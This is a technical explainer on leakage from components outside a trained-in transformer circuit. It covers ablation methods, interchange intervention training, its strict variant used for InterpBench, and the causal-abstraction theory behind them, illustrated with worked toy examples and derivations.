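# Keeping components outside a circuit from influencing a transformer's behaviour

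## Circuits, the components outside them, and ablation

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts compute its answers. Much of the work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and many of its findings describe circuits. A circuit is a small set of a network's components, with the connections between them, that researchers consider responsible for a given task, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Calling a circuit responsible for a task implies that the rest of the network does not carry it out. Leakage is any influence that the remaining components have on the output for that task. Researchers encounter leakage both when they look for circuits in trained networks and when they train a network to contain a circuit they have chosen. In the second case, they have tried to remove it by penalising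 it during training, blocking the training signal outside the circuit, and freezing the weights there.

### The residual stream

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a series of layers. A typical layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and one MLP block (a multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Each head and each MLP block counts as one node.

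The nodes do not hand their results to one another in a chain. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described them as sharing a residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Every node reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in. Write x₀ for the initial vectors and a₁, a₂, … for what the nodes add, in order. Then

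x_final = x₀ + a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ

and the network reads its output off x_final. Each term aⱼ is itself a function of the stream as it stood when node j read it, which means of x₀ plus everything that nodes in earlier positions had added. (Heads in the same layer work in parallel and do not read each other's results.)

So a node can affect the output in two ways. Its own term is part of the final sum, and it also changes what every later node reads. It can affect even distant layers, because whatever it adds stays in the stream unless a later node cancels it. If a head in layer 1 adds 2 along some direction, and an MLP block in layer 10 reads that direction with weight 0.5, the MLP block receives 1 from the head, as if the two were directly connected. Elhage and colleagues call these implied connections virtual weights, and compute them by multiplying the output weights of the earlier layer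 by the input weights of the later one. This view is still standard. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) starts from the premise that any component's output can influence any component downstream.

An earlier node can influence a later one through the residual stream, but it doesn't always do so. The stream has hundreds of dimensions even in small language models, and a head often works with only 64 or 128 of them, so one node may write to directions that the other doesn't read. The architecture doesn't enforce this separation, which depends entirely on the weights learned in training.

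### Circuits and leakage

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-studied circuit in a language model. The circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The paper traces this behaviour to 26 heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the rest copy the remaining name to the output.

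They also defined a circuit exactly, treating the whole model M as a graph of nodes and the circuit C as part of that graph. C defines its own function, which is computed by disabling every node of M outside C and running the model. If C fully accounts for the task, the output should match that of the intact model. A mismatch means that some node outside C was contributing.

The meaning of a mismatch depends on where the circuit came from. Wang and colleagues found their circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI had trained with no such circuit in mind. If heads outside the circuit also influence the choice of name, the description of the circuit, not the model, is wrong or at least incomplete, and researchers should amend it. The circuit's boundary may be imprecise in any case. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks from five language models and found that the circuits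 overlapped heavily at the level of heads and MLP blocks. With one of their two discovery methods, disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling the circuits of other tasks. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points.

Researchers can also specify a circuit first and then train a transformer to implement it. They write a high-level model, a small program or causal graph that performs the task, and choose an alignment, which assigns each of its variables to particular nodes of the transformer. They then train the transformer until those nodes behave like the variables. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) used this approach to build *InterpBench*, a collection of small transformers with circuits specified in advance. Every node outside the alignment is supposed to have no effect. If one does, which is called leakage, the training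 has failed, and researchers can't fix this by redrawing the circuit, because the circuit was the specification. In a later account of *InterpBench*, first author Rohan Gupta recalls complaining early in the project that models trained by the existing method, interchange intervention training (IIT), which tests only the aligned nodes, would be "leaky".

### Three ways to replace an activation

To find out whether a node matters, researchers ablate it. They replace the node's activation (the vector it adds to the residual stream) with another value as the network runs, and see how the output changes. Ablation methods differ in which replacement value they use.

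Resample ablation takes the replacement from a second input. The base input is the one the network is processing, and the source input supplies the replacement. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the network on the source input and save the activation of the chosen node.
2. Run the network on the base input, overwriting that node's activation with the saved one.
3. Compare the output with the correct output for the base input.

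Replacing a node's activation on a base input with its activation on a source input is called interchange intervention or activation patching, among other names. *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (Anders and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) explains it with the task of adding three numbers. Suppose the base input is 1, 2, 3, the source input is 4, 5, 6, and one node computes the sum of the first two numbers. Resampling that node replaces 3 with 9, so the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. If it does, the node holds the partial sum. Resampling a node outside the circuit should leave the answer at 6, whatever the source input.

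Mean ablation replaces the activation with the node's average over a dataset, and zero ablation replaces it with zeros. For example, suppose a head adds two numbers to the residual stream. The first is always 5 and represents the presence of a name. The second represents which name it is, with 3 for Mary and −1 for John. The two names are equally common in the dataset, so the average activation is (5, 1). The base input contains Mary, and the source input contains John.

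| Ablation | (5, 3) becomes | What it keeps | What it destroys or adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | (5, −1) | The constant signal that a name is present | Replaces "Mary" with "John" |
| Mean | (5, 1) | The constant signal that a name is present | Erases which name it is, leaving a value the head never produces |
| Zero | (0, 0) | Nothing | Erases the name and the constant signal |

The constant part can matter a good deal. A later neuron inside the circuit might not use the second number and instead compute max(0, s + f − 4), where s is the circuit's own signal and f is the head's first number. With s = 2 and f = 5, the neuron gives 3. Resample and mean ablation leave f at 5, so the neuron still gives 3 and the head appears to have no influence. Zero ablation sets f to 0, so the neuron gives max(0, −2) = 0 and the circuit's signal disappears. Wang and colleagues avoided zero ablation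 because zero is an arbitrary value and later nodes may rely on a node's average activation as a fixed offset. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried to cut models down to their circuits, and had to keep more components with zero ablation than with mean ablation.

The head in this example is leaking by the broad definition, because the output depends on its 5. But the 5 is the same for every input of the task, so it carries no information about which input the network is processing. Resample ablation cannot detect a constant contribution like this.

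Patching also does not detect anything on which the base and source inputs agree. If both sentences contain the name Mary, the swap leaves the name unchanged and can't test how the model handles it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from a sentence about the Louvre tests where the model handles the landmark, while using the same sentence in Italian tests where it handles the language. To check a whole circuit, they recommend patching all non-circuit nodes at once, using a wide range of source inputs that vary everything the circuit is supposed to compute.

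Patching them together matters because either of two nodes may be enough to produce an effect. Resampling only one then changes nothing, so each appears to have no effect when tested alone. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads that copy the name to the output only when the heads that normally do so are disabled. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) treats the problem more formally, deriving for idealised pairs of components which interactions go undetected when only one place is patched at a time.

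An ablation can also do damage beyond that caused by removing information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, the loss of information about the input that the activation carried to later nodes, from spoofing, the insertion of false or inconsistent information. They searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. For the median head or MLP block of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, the best constant did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 11.1% as much as zero ablation, so most of the damage measured with these usual methods came from spoofing.

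This seriously distorts measurements of how much a node contributes. It matters less when testing whether a node has been shut out, because neither deleting nor spoofing a node that nothing reads should change the output. If the output does change, though, the cause may be a combination of activations that no real input would produce.

There is no standard ablation method. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) reviewed seven studies and found that each differed from all the others in at least one choice of ablation method. Their own tests showed that these choices can substantially change a circuit's faithfulness score. A claim that nodes outside a circuit have no influence is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the ablation method used.

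### How training reaches every node

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. In training, a loss function then condenses the error in the output into a single number. The backward pass works from that number back through the network, using the chain rule of calculus, and computes a gradient for each weight: the rate at which the loss would change if the weight grew slightly. Finally, the weight update moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

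new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

A weight of 0.500 with a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.001 becomes 0.498. Training repeats this cycle many thousands of times.

The training signal travels backward along the same paths that carry a node's influence forward. If changing a head's output would lower the loss, the backward pass produces a gradient for that head, and the update makes the head more useful for the task, whether or not it belongs to the intended circuit. The three remedies act at different points in a training step. The penalty adds forward passes with non-circuit nodes ablated, gradient stopping cuts paths in the backward pass, and weight freezing prevents the update.

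### Models with an answer key

The main reason to train a circuit into a transformer is to test interpretability tools. Several algorithms now search for circuits automatically, and scoring them requires networks whose true circuits are known.

Circuits found by hand are unreliable guides to which components affect a model's output. Gupta and colleagues checked the IOI circuit by resampling nodes of GPT-2 small on 10,000 samples and counting how often the output differed from the correct one. The average was 2.8% for nodes in the circuit and 0.9% for nodes outside it, and some outside nodes scored higher than some inside. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name on about 0.7% of prompts with no intervention. Such errors also count towards the score, so most of the 0.9% may not be an effect of resampling. The individual outside nodes with high scores are better evidence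 that components outside the circuit affect the output. Gupta and colleagues left the first layer's MLP block out of these averages. Resampling it gave a wrong output 99.9% of the time, and the hand-found circuit does not include it because Wang and colleagues concentrated on attention heads.

The alternative is to build the network around the circuit. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond roughly to what attention heads and MLP blocks can do. One example program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input x, a, c, x, an MLP block first marks each "x", giving 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiled model's residual stream has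 14 dimensions: 12 for the input, one for the marks and one for the fractions. The model also has an attention layer and an MLP layer that the program does not need, and these add nothing to the stream.

That provides an exact ground truth for the circuit, since nothing can leak from the idle layers. But the resulting transformer is unusual. Tracr reserves separate dimensions for each variable, and most of the model's weights and activations are zero, whereas gradient descent leaves small non-zero values nearly everywhere. Gupta and colleagues compared the weight distributions of models for this same fraction task using the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. It was 6.87 between the Tracr model and an ordinarily trained one, and 0.16 between their own model and the ordinary one. A search algorithm can easily reject a component that is entirely zero, so success on a Tracr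 model is weak evidence of how well the algorithm performs on a network where every component does something. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled models as a minimum bar.

They also tried to make the models more natural by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The fraction model worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed sorting model also reached nearly perfect accuracy, but its layers no longer produced the same outputs as the original's because it had adopted a different encoding for one variable. Correct answers therefore did not guarantee that the model still matched its key. Gupta and colleagues also point out that the empty components stay at zero after compression.

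*InterpBench* aims to combine the known circuit of a compiled model with the weights of a trained one. It contains 86 transformers, of which 85 implement circuits compiled with Tracr and one implements a simplified version of the IOI circuit. Gupta and colleagues trained them by gradient descent with strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), which extends IIT by penalising the model when resampling a non-circuit node changes its output. In their comparison on 16 of the models, the search algorithm ACDC clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, another search algorithm. Earlier tests on a handful of circuits had not established this difference. However, the models are tiny, and each performs a single task. Gupta has since judged the project not really useful because the approach does not scale.

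To make the architecture more realistic, Gupta and colleagues gave most of these transformers up to four attention heads per layer, while the compiled originals usually have one or two. The extra heads lie outside the circuit, but unlike Tracr's idle layers, they have ordinary, trainable weights. If one of them helps with the task, the circuit used as the correct answer is wrong, and an algorithm that correctly reports the head gets a lower score.

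## How a network can match its intended circuit and still use other components

In interchange intervention training (IIT), a network can pass every test while a node outside the circuit decides the answer.

### Interchange intervention training

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced IIT to build a known causal structure into a network that otherwise learns from data. It needs a high-level model and an alignment, and each training step runs as follows:

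1. Draw a base input, a source input and a variable V of the high-level model.
2. Run the high-level model on the source input and note the value of V. Then run it on the base input with V fixed at that value. The output is the target.
3. Resample the nodes aligned with V in the network, using the same base and source inputs.
4. Penalise any difference between the network's output and the target, and update the weights.

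As a formula, the loss for a variable V is

IIT loss = Σ Loss( IntInv(H, b, s, V), IntInv(N, b, s, Π(V)) )

where the sum runs over pairs of a base input b and a source input s. H is the high-level model, N is the network, and Π(V) is the set of nodes aligned with V. IntInv(M, b, s, V) stands for the output of M on b when V has the value it would take on s. Loss is any ordinary measure of error, such as cross-entropy. Researchers usually add a behaviour loss, which is the network's error when nobody intervenes.

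The paper's smallest example shows what this adds to ordinary training. A network with two hidden units computes the logical AND of two inputs, p and q (1 for true, 0 for false). The first unit computes 0.45p + 0.05q, the second computes 0.05p + 0.5q, and the network answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1. It is right on all four inputs, since the sum is 1.05 when both are true and at most 0.55 otherwise. The high-level model has one variable for each input, and each hidden unit is aligned with one of these variables.

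With base input (false, true) and source input (true, false), taking the first variable from the source makes both variables true, so the high-level model answers "true". The same swap in the network adds 0.45 from the source to 0.5 from the base, giving 0.95, and the network answers "false". Six of the 32 possible tests (two variables, 16 ordered pairs of inputs) fail in this way, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 81.25%. A single IIT update raised IIA to 100% without changing the network's ordinary answers.

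Both hidden units in this network have a counterpart in the high-level model, so nothing lies outside the circuit. The paper's larger experiments used networks with components outside the circuit. In one, the input was a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determined which of the other three the network should name. The high-level model described only how to choose which digit to name, so components with no counterpart in it had to recognise the digits, and their influence was not a failure. Such influence became a failure when Gupta and colleagues used the same kind of training to produce models whose circuits would serve as an answer key.

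The formula has no term for swapping the activation of a non-circuit node, which Gupta and colleagues identify as the method's main shortcoming. IIT still trains these nodes, however. Geiger and colleagues explain that the backward pass splits in two at the swap and continues through both the run on the base input and the run on the source input. Any non-circuit node on either route receives a gradient, and the update adjusts it in whatever way lowers the loss.

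### A later node that copies the circuit

An invented example, not taken from the papers on IIT, shows the problem with only two nodes. The input x is +1 or −1, and the task is to output x. The high-level model has one variable, V = x, and outputs V. In the network, the aligned node computes h1 = x. A later node outside the circuit copies it, so h2 = h1. The network outputs the sign of h1 + 2·h2.

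| Base | Source | Resample h1 | Target | Resample h2 alone | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1 + 2 = 3, so +1 | +1 | 1 + 2 = 3, so +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 − 2 = −3, so −1 | −1 | 1 − 2 = −1, so **−1** | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 1 + 2 = 3, so +1 | +1 | −1 + 2 = 1, so **+1** | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 − 2 = −3, so −1 | −1 | −1 − 2 = −3, so −1 | −1 |

The network outputs the target every time h1 is resampled, so the IIT loss is zero if Loss counts wrong answers. Resampling h2 alone flips the answer whenever the two inputs differ. h2 determines every answer because 2·h2 always outweighs h1.

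IIT does not detect this because h2 comes after h1. When the swap changes h1, the network recomputes h2 from the new value, so the two still agree. The test measures the total effect of h1, including its effects through later nodes, so it cannot distinguish a circuit that produces the answer on its own from one whose signal goes through other nodes first.

On ordinary inputs, h2 only passes on what the circuit has computed. Its influence is still leakage, because the circuit as specified has h1 feeding the output directly.

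Training can also favour such copies. Suppose the network outputs the log-odds of +1 as h1 + w·h2, and the loss is cross-entropy. With w = 0, the non-circuit node h2 has no influence, and the loss on every swap of h1 is ln(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.31. With w = 2, that loss falls to ln(1 + e⁻³) ≈ 0.05, and the behaviour loss falls by the same amount. Strengthening h1 could achieve the same improvement, but neither loss penalises using h2 instead. Gupta and colleagues found influential non-circuit nodes in IIT-trained transformers whose IIA was 100%.

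In one example, the high-level model computes 3x + 2, and the network has three nodes, only one of which, the aligned node, is in the circuit. The network is perfectly accurate and the aligned node behaves as it should under intervention, but the other two nodes still affect the output. They may be doing part of the computation that belongs in the aligned node.

A simple example has an aligned node a = x, a later node b = 2a, and a node c = 2 that ignores the input. The output is a + b + c. On the base input 1, the network correctly gives 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. Resampling a from the source input 4 gives 4 + 8 + 2 = 14, which is what the high-level model gives for 4. Resampling b alone gives 1 + 8 + 2 = 11, although the answer should still be 5, so resampling reveals that b leaks. Resampling c has no effect because c is 2 on every input, so resample ablation cannot detect this kind of constant contribution,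 even though the network needs it to give the right answer.

### When zero loss does rule out leakage

Under some conditions, a perfect IIT score gives information about a node that nobody swapped. The derivation below is not from the IIT papers, but it uses only the definition of the loss.

Suppose the correct answer depends on the input only through V, so that the aligned node carries all the information the task requires. Suppose also that the input reaches the output through just two nodes, the aligned node a and a non-circuit node n, and that neither reads from the other. Write F(a, n) for the output and y(x) for the correct answer on input x. If the IIT loss is zero over all pairs of inputs, then

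F(a(s), n(b)) = y(s) for every base b and source s.

Resampling n on base b from source s puts the network in the state F(a(b), n(s)). Resampling a on base s from source b produces the same state. The equation already covers that case and gives the output y(b), which is the correct answer for the original base b. Every resampling of n therefore leaves the output correct, even though training never included one.

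This holds only for activation values that real inputs produce. It also fails as soon as any of the conditions does:

- **The non-circuit node comes later.** This is the case of h1 and h2 above.
- **The non-circuit node comes earlier.** Let n = x, let the aligned node copy it, and let the output be a. Resampling a always gives the right answer. Resampling n changes a as well, and the answer flips.
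- **There are several non-circuit nodes.** Let a, n₁ and n₂ all equal x, and let the answer be the sign of a + n₁ − n₂. The last two terms cancel on every real input, so swaps of a go well. Resampling n₁ alone from −1 on the base input +1 gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, a wrong answer. The derivation still covers resampling n₁ and n₂ together from the same source, which gives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1.
- **The aligned node lacks some of the information.** In the earlier example of adding three numbers, let a non-circuit node supply the third number. Swaps of the aligned node, which holds the sum of the first two, still go well, but resampling the other node gives 3 + 6 = 9 instead of 6.

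Transformers rarely meet these conditions. They have many nodes in successive layers, and the initial vectors stay in the residual stream, which gives the input another route to the output. Training also covers only a sample of input pairs, and a cross-entropy loss approaches zero without reaching it. So in practice, a good IIT score doesn't determine how the non-circuit nodes behave.

### What zero loss proves

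Geiger and colleagues, who introduced IIT, made a stronger claim for it. They proved that when the loss is zero, the high-level model and the network give the same output under every aligned swap. No term of the loss can be negative, so if the sum is zero, each term is zero and the two outputs match. They then stated that this agreement amounts to a constructive abstraction, which in the theory of causal models means that a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a more detailed one.

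*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) defines constructive abstraction. The definition divides the variables of the detailed model into one group for each high-level variable, plus a possibly empty group of leftovers. A function τ maps each complete state of the detailed model to a high-level state, ignoring the leftovers. A low-level intervention corresponds to a high-level one if applying τ to all the low-level states compatible with the first gives exactly the set of high-level states compatible with the second. In a constructive abstraction, every low-level intervention that has a high-level counterpart must have the same effect as that counterpart.

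Gupta objects that constructive abstraction also constrains the leftover variables, meaning the nodes outside the circuit. Fixing a leftover variable doesn't rule out any high-level state, because the other variables can still take any values. The corresponding high-level intervention is therefore the empty one, which changes nothing. So in a constructive abstraction, fixing a node outside the circuit must leave the answer unchanged, and IIT never checks whether it does. Gupta had the AI model Claude write out the formal version of this argument.

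An example from Beckers and Halpern supports this reading. The detailed model describes an object by its velocity, height and mass, and the high-level model describes it by its kinetic and potential energy. When velocity, height and mass all equal 1, the energies are 0.5 and 9.81. Setting the mass to 2 doubles both energies. But an object of mass 2 can have any pair of energies, given the right velocity and height, so the corresponding high-level intervention is to do nothing, which leaves the energies at 0.5 and 9.81. The energy model therefore fails the requirement. Beckers and Halpern recover a weaker relation by disallowing interventions on the mass alone. IIT restricts interventions in much the same way, since it doesn't intervene on non-circuit nodes.

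Gupta also gives a counterexample, a network with two hidden units, only one of which is aligned. Its IIT loss is zero, but fixing the other unit at a suitable value flips the output. The equations below are two reconstructions of this idea that differ in whether resampling could reveal the problem.

In the first, h1 = x and h2 = 0 on every input, and the answer is the sign of h1 + 2·h2. Swapping h1 always gives the right answer. Fixing h2 at −1 on the input +1 gives 1 − 2 = −1, which flips the answer, but no input produces h2 = −1. Resampling h2 replaces 0 with 0, so it cannot detect the dependence. By the derivation above, any version in which the two units work side by side and are the only routes from input to output must rely on values that no input produces.

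The second reconstruction is the earlier network, in which h2 = h1. Here h2 takes the value −1 when the input is −1, so resampling reveals the problem immediately.

The second version shows that zero IIT loss does not guarantee a constructive abstraction as Beckers and Halpern define it. The first version is more debatable, because their definition gives each variable a set of possible values, and someone has to choose the set for h2. There is nothing to test if the set contains only 0, but if it contains every number, almost no transformer could pass, because a large enough arbitrary activation will nearly always change the output.

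Gupta writes that a penalty on interventions outside the circuit, as in strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), provides exactly the missing condition. However, the penalty does this only for values that come from resampling. The first network would incur no penalty, but it still violates the definition if h2 may take any value.

Geiger and several of the same colleagues had already restated the full definition, including the requirement about all corresponding interventions, in an appendix to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines constructive abstraction differently. It puts low-level variables that have no high-level counterpart in a separate group, calls them "forgotten", and translates only interventions on the other groups. This definition does not require forgotten variables to have no effect.

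In one of the paper's examples, a small network computes the larger of two positive numbers from three hidden units. The first two hold x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, with negative values replaced by 0. The third holds x₁ + x₂, and the output is half the sum of the three. For 3 and 5, the units hold 0, 2 and 8, and the output is 5. The paper's simplified model leaves out the third unit and computes its contribution to the output directly from the inputs. That model is a constructive abstraction of the network by the 2025 definition, yet the network still uses the third unit. Replacing the unit's 8 with 2, the value it holds for the inputs 1 and 1, changes the output from 5 to 2.

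This is reasonable in an explanation, since a summary has to leave things out. A circuit benchmark also needs a guarantee that whatever the summary omits has no effect on the network's behaviour.

The newer definition, from 2025, also allows some values of a group of variables to have no translation, whereas Beckers and Halpern require one for every value the group can take. When researchers build the translation from interchange interventions, they define it only for activations that some input produces. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accordingly note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that constructive abstraction concerns interventions constrained by what happens in the model on its actual inputs.

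Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, observe that there is no consensus on which of several closely related notions of abstraction suits which situation. They treat constructive abstraction and abstraction based on interchange interventions as separate notions, and describe interchange interventions as weaker than general ones. Abstraction based on interchange interventions is the better name for what IIT establishes. But the distinction wouldn't by itself expose a leak, because in their account of both notions each low-level intervention comes from a high-level one, so neither covers a node with no high-level counterpart. Researchers have to test the non-circuit nodes separately, whichever term applies.

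The LessWrong post *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a related difficulty in a model whose two input variables are always equal, either both 0 or both 1. Only the first affects the output. A simplified model in which only the second affects the output still passes the formal test for a causal abstraction, because the test intervenes only on intermediate variables and never changes one input without the other. On the input (1, 0), which the test leaves out, the simplified model predicts 0 and the real one gives 1. IIT attributes h2's role to h1 for the same reason, since the two nodes have matching values in every state that the training covers. One commenter suggested adding to the explanation an explicit condition that the two inputs are equal. The post's author replied that this would make the predictions correct but would not make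 the simplified model a good account of the mechanism.

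## Resample ablation as a training penalty

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds a test of non-circuit nodes to IIT. Gupta later reduced this test to two steps: resampling a node that shouldn't belong to the circuit, and requiring the output to stay exactly the same.

### The three steps

For most of *InterpBench*, the high-level model is a compiled Tracr transformer. Gupta and colleagues aligned each attention head in the Tracr model with a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new network, and each MLP block with the new network's MLP block in the same layer.

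For every batch of base and source inputs, the algorithm updates the network's weights three times:

1. The IIT step draws a variable of the high-level model and applies the IIT loss to the nodes aligned with it.
2. The strictness step draws one non-circuit node and resamples it. The loss compares the output with the correct answer for the base input.
3. The behaviour step applies the behaviour loss to the base input, without a swap.

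A fixed weight multiplies each loss before the update. For a non-circuit node n, the new term is

strictness loss = Σ Loss( y_b, IntInv(N, b, s, n) )

where y_b is the correct answer for the base input b, and the sum runs over pairs of base and source inputs as before. In the IIT step, the target can change with the source input. Here it never does.

The strictness loss uses the correct answer as its target, which early in training differs from what the network would have answered without the swap. A network that gets most answers wrong has a high strictness loss even if the resampled node has no influence. At that stage, the strictness step is mostly a second ordinary training step with one node's output resampled. Once the network is accurate, its answer without the swap matches the correct answer, so the two possible targets are the same.

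The invented network in which h2 copies h1 shows what the new term changes. Let the log-odds of +1 be v·h1 + w·h2, where v is the strength of the circuit and w is the strength of the non-circuit copy. The table below compares three versions of the network, using cross-entropy loss averaged over all pairs of inputs. The last column is the weighted sum of the three losses, with a strictness weight of 0.4 and weights of 1 for the other two.

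| Network | IIT loss | Behaviour loss | Strictness loss | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 1, w = 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| v = 1, w = 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| v = 3, w = 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The strictness loss breaks the tie between the second network and the third, in favour of the one that uses only its circuit.

The first two rows show what happens if training fails to strengthen h1. With a strictness weight of 0.4, the network that relies on the copy still has the lower total. Giving up h2 becomes the better of those two options only when the weight exceeds about 1.4. So the size of the penalty matters most where the circuit itself performs the task poorly.

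### Settings

Gupta and colleagues gave the IIT and behaviour losses a weight of 1 in the 16 main models of *InterpBench*, and set the strictness weight separately for each task. The strictness weight is 0.4 for nine tasks, 0.5 for one, 1 for five and 10 for the fraction task. The fraction task outputs a number, so its loss is mean squared error instead of the cross-entropy used for classification tasks. The only other numerical task among the 16 has a strictness weight of 0.4, so the type of loss doesn't explain the fraction task's high weight.

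Training used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each weight's step size according to its recent gradients, with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 512. Each task had between 20,000 and 120,000 random training inputs, plus a validation set a fifth of that size. SIIA, the strict counterpart of IIA, is the share of swaps of non-circuit nodes that leave the output unchanged. Training stopped when both measures reached 100% on the validation set, which usually took between one and eight hours on a single GPU.

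The released settings are worth checking alongside the paper when reproducing the models. A table published with the models, *benchmark_cases_metadata.csv*, lists a learning rate of 0.01 for most of the main models and 0.0005 for one.

Gupta and colleagues varied the strictness weight on four randomly chosen tasks, training for at most ten epochs (passes through the data). On average, accuracy, IIA and SIIA were all highest at 0.5, half the weight of the other losses. Lower weights reduced SIIA, and higher weights reduced IIA. Lowering the weight from 0.5 reduced scores by up to 20%, while raising it reduced them by no more than 10%.

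A second experiment covered seven tasks, with 20 epochs and ten random seeds. Scores were nearly the same across seeds on some tasks and varied widely on others. The average standard deviation was 8.07 for SIIA, 9.37 for IIA and 7.04 for accuracy. Some tasks had not reached 100% when training ended. Because the scores varied this much, the best value from four tasks is only a starting point for tuning.

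The penalty enforces the circuit's boundary only at the level of detail that the alignment uses. In the Tracr-based models, that level is the whole attention head. The penalty doesn't constrain the parts inside a head, so a head in the circuit may contribute through where it attends, what it copies, or both. The alignment is coarser in the IOI model, which has six layers of four heads, because each node of the high-level model corresponds to an entire layer. Two heads in an aligned layer can divide the work in any way without incurring the penalty.

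Because that model also has to predict ordinary text, Gupta and colleagues applied the IIT and strictness losses only to the last token, and gave them ten times the weight of the ordinary prediction loss on the other tokens.

### What the penalty punishes

Gupta and colleagues note that a non-circuit node can still make a constant contribution to the output under the strictness loss. They don't derive this, but in a simple case the exact size of the penalty can be derived in a few lines.

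Suppose the output is a number, the loss is squared error, and the output depends on the non-circuit node n only linearly:

output on b = g(b) + w·n(b)

Here w is the direction along which the output reads the node, and g(b) is everything the rest of the network contributes. Write X(b) for w·n(b), the node's contribution on input b. If the network is right when nobody intervenes, then g(b) + X(b) = y_b. Resampling n replaces X(b) with X(s), so the output becomes

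g(b) + X(s) = y_b + X(s) − X(b)

and the squared error is (X(s) − X(b))². The base and source inputs are independent draws from the same set, so X(s) and X(b) have the same mean μ and the same variance. Therefore

E[(X(s) − X(b))²] = E[X(s)²] + E[X(b)²] − 2·E[X(s)]·E[X(b)] = 2·(E[X²] − μ²) = 2·Var(w·n)

The expected penalty is twice the variance of the node's contribution and doesn't depend on the mean. For example, suppose a node contributes 4 on half the inputs and 6 on the other half, so the variance is 1. The contributions differ in half of all pairs of inputs, each with a squared error of 4, so the expected penalty is 2. It would also be 2 if the contributions were −1 and +1, or 99 and 101. If the node contributed 5 on every input, the penalty would be zero.

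Mean ablation replaces X(b) with μ, so the expected squared error is Var(w·n), half the penalty from resample ablation. Zero ablation removes the contribution, so the expected squared error is Var(w·n) + μ². For the node that contributes 4 or 6, the penalties are 2 for resample ablation, 1 for mean ablation and 26 for zero ablation. Only zero ablation would train a network to remove constant contributions. A model can therefore pass every resampling test and still change its answers when a non-circuit node is set to zero.

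The calculation also works before the network is accurate. After the swap, the output is g(b) + X(s), and X(s) is independent of the base input. The expected squared error is then

Var(g − y) + Var(X) + (E[g − y] + μ)²

Of these terms, only Var(X) and μ depend on the node. Whatever the rest of the network does, the strictness loss is lowest when the node contributes the same amount on every input and that amount cancels the average error of everything else. The loss therefore not only permits a constant contribution but rewards a useful one.

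This form also explains the factor of 2. In an accurate network, g − y equals −X, so both variance terms equal Var(X). One term measures the disturbance from the wrong activation, and the other measures the gap left by the missing correct one.

If later nodes depend non-linearly on n, the penalty no longer equals twice a variance, but it is still zero for a node with the same activation on every input. Gupta and colleagues add that training makes non-circuit nodes constant only for inputs like those of the task. On other inputs, these nodes may vary and affect the output.

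Classification tasks, which make up 14 of the 16 main tasks, leave more room for variation. Suppose the rest of the network favours the correct answer with log-odds of 10, and a non-circuit node adds +1 or −1. Swapping +1 for −1 lowers the log-odds from 11 to 9. The answer stays the same, so SIIA is 100%, and the cross-entropy rises only from about 0.00002 to 0.0001, which leaves almost no training signal to remove the variation. Increasing the circuit's contribution to the log-odds can therefore satisfy the penalty nearly as well as reducing the node's. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients of their finished models were very small, and suggested that training to 100% IIA and SIIA might be the reason.

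### Writing less or reading less

Training can reduce the penalised quantity, Var(w·n), by shrinking either what the node writes, n, or the weights with which the rest of the network reads it, w. Suppose a node writes +3 or −3 along some direction, equally often, and the output reads that direction with a weight of 0.5. The contribution is ±1.5, which has a variance of 2.25, and the expected penalty is twice that, 4.5. If the node's output shrinks to ±0.3, the penalty falls to 0.045. It falls to the same value if the node's output stays at ±3 and the reading weight shrinks to 0.05.

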